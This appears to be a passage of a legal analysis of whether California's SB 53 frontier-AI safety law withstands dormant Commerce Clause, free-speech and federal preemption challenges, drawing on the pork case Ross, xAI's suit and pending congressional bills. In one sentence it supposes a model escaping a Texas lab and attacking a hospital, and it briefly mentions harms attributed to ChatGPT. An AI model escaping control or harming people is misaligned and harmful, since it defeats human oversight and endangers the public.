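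The farmers conceded that the law didn't discriminate, but argued that three older cases about milk, liquor and beer prices had created an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court disagreed. It read all three cases as about protectionism, and pointed out that nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders. Even the four dissenting justices agreed that there was no such rule.

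On *Pike* balancing, the justices split in an odd way:

| Justices | Could a court weigh these costs against these benefits? | Had the farmers alleged a large enough burden on trade? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for balancing |

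Six justices thought courts could do the balancing, and five thought the burden was large enough. The farmers lost 5–4 because only four justices agreed with them on both points. So an AI developer with strong evidence about costs can still use *Pike*.

*Ross* strongly supports California's power to regulate a developer that trains its models in Texas and sells them in Los Angeles. If California can ban the sale of pork because of how a farmer in Iowa kept the pig, it can probably attach conditions to the sale of a model because of how a company in Texas trained it.

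A footnote in the opinion helps the developer, though. The farmers had cited *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which the Court struck down an Illinois law that let the state block company takeovers even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. Justice Gorsuch wrote in the footnote that the Illinois law differed from the pork rule because it directly regulated deals outside the state by people with no connection to Illinois. He added that the problem with such a law might lie in the territorial limits of state power in general, rather than in the dormant Commerce Clause, but either would limit what a state can regulate outside its borders.

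### Laws on sales in other states

Lower courts have struck down laws for this reason. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that gave artists 5% of the price when someone resold their work. The law covered sales in California and sales anywhere by California residents. The court struck down the second part, since California couldn't regulate a sale in New York just because the seller lived in Los Angeles. It left the rest of the law in place.

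That was eight years before *Ross*, but a case from Minnesota suggests that courts still use the idea. Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached its residents. Manufacturers typically sold these drugs to wholesalers in other states, who then supplied Minnesota. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court for several Midwestern states, kept the law on hold because it controlled the price of sales that took place entirely outside Minnesota. California's pork rule also affected companies in other states, but it did so by setting a condition on what shops in California could sell.

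The Eighth Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in California, and the Ninth Circuit could still decide that *Ross* has weakened *Sam Francis*. Until it does, a law that covers business done entirely outside the state is at risk of being struck down.

### A developer in San Francisco and a developer in Austin

Suppose two developers each train a frontier model in Texas and sell it to Californians, but one has its offices in San Francisco and the other has moved everything to Austin.

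| Question | Offices in San Francisco | Offices in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Can a California court hear the case? | Yes, whatever it concerns | Yes, if it relates to the Californian business |
| Does California's presumption protect the developer? | Mostly not, because its managers act in California | Perhaps, for incidents and internal use in Texas |
| Does SB 53 discriminate? | No | No |
| Does it regulate business entirely outside California? | Only in unusual cases | Arguably, when it covers an unreleased model |
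| Is the burden "clearly excessive"? | Probably not | Probably not |

The San Francisco developer has one fairly good argument. SB 53, read literally, requires a published report even if a company releases a model only in Japan. This looks a lot like California's attempt to regulate a resident's sale of a painting in New York. A court that agreed would probably exempt foreign releases and leave the rest of the act in force, as the Ninth Circuit did with out-of-state art sales.

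The Austin developer would have to publish a report on any new frontier model it sold to Californians, and the pork case supports that duty. The developer would have a stronger case against the quarterly summaries about internal use, because if a model has never left Austin, no sale of it in California justifies requiring them. California would have to argue that the summaries are a reasonable condition on the company's other sales in the state, or that a model that escaped in Texas could attack a hospital in Fresno.

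The *Pike* test is easier for the state to pass as long as compliance is cheap. At the assumed $10 million a year, SB 53 would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. Only local benefits count under *Pike*, so if Californians would bear an eighth of the damage, the cut would have to be eight percentage points, which is a large reduction for a disclosure law to achieve. But the state doesn't have to break even, because the developer must prove that the burden clearly exceeds the benefits, and some benefits, such as lives saved, are hard to price.

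A stricter law would be easier to challenge. In the worked example, a one-month halt cost $1 billion, and a state order to shut down a model would affect customers in all 50 states. In November 2026, California's panel recommended giving officials the power to order such a shutdown, so the legislature would be wise to gather evidence of the danger to Californians before granting it.

The RAISE Act's narrower wording gives New York a simpler defence, because a judge doesn't have to guess whether the legislature meant to regulate a laboratory in Austin that has nothing to do with New York. California could make SB 53 safer in court by limiting it to developers that work in the state or offer their models there. The change would exempt only companies that California could hardly punish anyway.

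### Can a developer treat each state differently?

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. It says state rules on development burden companies everywhere and do little for the residents of the state that makes them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, similarly objects that one state's rules on training end up governing people in other states who never voted for them.

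These are sensible reasons for Congress to act, but weaker reasons for a court to strike down a law. The pork farmers made much the same complaints about California's pig rules, which Iowans couldn't vote on either, and they lost.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes the case for the states. It starts with the 1997 decision *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, in which a federal judge struck down a New York law on adult material online. Websites then had no good way to tell which visitors were New Yorkers, so they could obey the law only by changing what everyone saw.

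In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on certain pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, and noted how much the internet had changed. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that companies can now locate users, switch features on and off and follow different rules in different states. A challenge to an AI law should therefore require evidence that compliance is infeasible or far too expensive. This argument is by analogy, since *Paxton* was a free-speech case, but it fits well with the caution in *Ross*.

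The argument works for deployment. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back a month later with an age question for Italian users, and it could do something similar in California.

It works less well for training, because a second large run for California alone would cost billions of dollars. A Californian ban on certain training data could therefore determine what the developer sold everywhere, which is close to the problem the judge saw in *Pataki*. The essay also says that state AI laws generally don't try to regulate conduct entirely outside the state, which is hard to reconcile with SB 53's definition of a frontier developer.

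California still has two good replies. First, the pork farmers also argued that splitting their supply chain would be difficult and expensive, and they lost. Second, SB 53 doesn't tell developers how to train their models. A developer has to write one safety framework and publish it on its website, which doesn't require a second model. A future rule that changed the training itself would be a more direct test of the essay's argument.

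### Free speech and disclosure

Developers can also challenge a disclosure law on grounds unrelated to borders. xAI has sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The duty applies to systems "publicly available to Californians", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Deploying a system to Californians therefore triggers the duty to disclose information about its training.

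xAI said the law forced it to speak, exposed its trade secrets and took its property without compensation. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought it probably required only commercial speech, because it gave people information they could use to choose between AI models, and courts allow states more room to regulate such speech. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he found xAI's claims about trade secrets too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, which made it harder for xAI to say that compliance was impossible.

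The judge decided only that xAI was unlikely to win, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

If xAI wins, SB 53's public reports could be at legal risk too. Bernal's reasoning fits reports about models that customers can buy, but it fits less well when a developer must describe risks from models that nobody outside the company can use. SB 53's summaries of internal risk assessments may be easier to defend because they are confidential, so the developer isn't telling the public anything.

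The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in a dispute over California's climate rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The business groups that sued argued mainly that the rules compelled speech. SB 53 also requires companies to assess and describe risks, so a developer could cite this ruling against it. The state could answer that a developer knows much more about its own model than a company knows about the future climate.

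### What the president can do without Congress

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to any state whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a campaign group that opposes the order.

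An executive order can't preempt a state law, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. The federal government can ask a court to find that a state law violates the Constitution, but it has to win on the same arguments as any developer. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Congress must authorise conditions on federal grants and that the conditions must relate to the grant's purpose. A rule about AI safety has little to do with the purpose of a grant for laying broadband cables.

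The sum is probably too small to persuade California. The state's whole share of the broadband programme was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of one year's state budget, and the order affects only the part left over after building networks.

Smaller or friendlier states have been easier to influence. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate, calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill". The bill used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and required public safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, who is also a Republican, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

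Colorado weakened its AI law after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The 2024 AI Act mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once. The lawsuits may have decided only the timing or details of the change. They set no precedent, so California can learn little from them about how a court would treat SB 53. Newsom, unlike Polis, has since asked for stricter rules.

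In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement isn't a binding rule, and a judge could ignore it. It would also be hard to find a conflict between the federal ban on deceiving consumers and SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

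In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force that takes over the earlier group's work and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits in this area, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Most of the task force's stated aims concern foreign governments and criminals misusing AI. The department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53, but it still could.

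### What Congress might do

Congress could preempt SB 53, and courts would have little reason to object, since frontier AI is part of interstate commerce. But Congress has declined several times to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

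The most serious attempt since then began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

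The draft would have replaced those laws with federal rules that were stricter in several ways. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation in total. In the worked example, a state needed a $200 million fine to enforce an audit law through fines alone, and a developer that defied the federal rules for 200 days could owe that much.

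The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety rules and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53. Laws already in force might survive because the ban covers only "new" obligations, but the earlier comment from Trahan's office suggests the sponsors meant to replace them.

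On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a very different version that makes the federal rules a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that more protective state laws would survive, and that the full text wasn't yet public. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Politico reported that her version also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

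Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a draft bill that would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | Likely effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Freeze AI laws for ten years | Blocked, had it passed with the freeze |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Displace conflicting rules | Mostly survives |
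| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Freeze rules on building models for three years | Replaced by federal rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new duties on risk transparency, audits and incidents | Core duties probably replaced |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | Set a federal minimum | Survives where it is more protective |

Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the 48-hour deadline that California's panel proposed would clearly survive. Audits are harder to compare, because Illinois requires one every year and the June draft required two, but a thorough annual audit might protect people better than two quick ones.

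A federal minimum could also help California with its constitutional problem. Congress can permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it must say so very clearly. If the final text expressly allowed states to regulate developers that train elsewhere, the Austin developer would lose much of its argument. A vague clause preserving state law probably wouldn't be enough.

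Technology companies still want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complains of conflicting state laws, such as those that require age checks but limit the personal data a company may use for them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that smaller businesses might leave some states. The age-check and data rules do conflict, but the frontier AI laws cover only a few very large companies and have similar requirements. The association also estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue, based on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

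November's elections made full preemption much less likely. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to block a bill but not to pass one alone, since most bills require 60 Senate votes and Democrats would need four Republicans to reach that number. If Trump vetoed a federal minimum, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him. Keith reports that none of the three speakers on a December panel, including Schruers and Fiefia, predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

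Even the FRONTIER Act as first introduced would leave general laws in place. California could still sue a developer for a public nuisance or for misleading the public, as it is suing OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT did to users.

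General laws are a poor substitute for SB 53's reporting rules, because they mostly let a state act after something has gone wrong and don't require developers to send regular reports about models that nobody outside the company has seen. The Los Angeles Times reports that California still doesn't know the full extent of OpenAI's incidents because the company hasn't answered the state's detailed questions. If Congress removed the state's reporting rules without replacing them, California would have to rely on subpoenas like the ones that have so far failed to get those answers.
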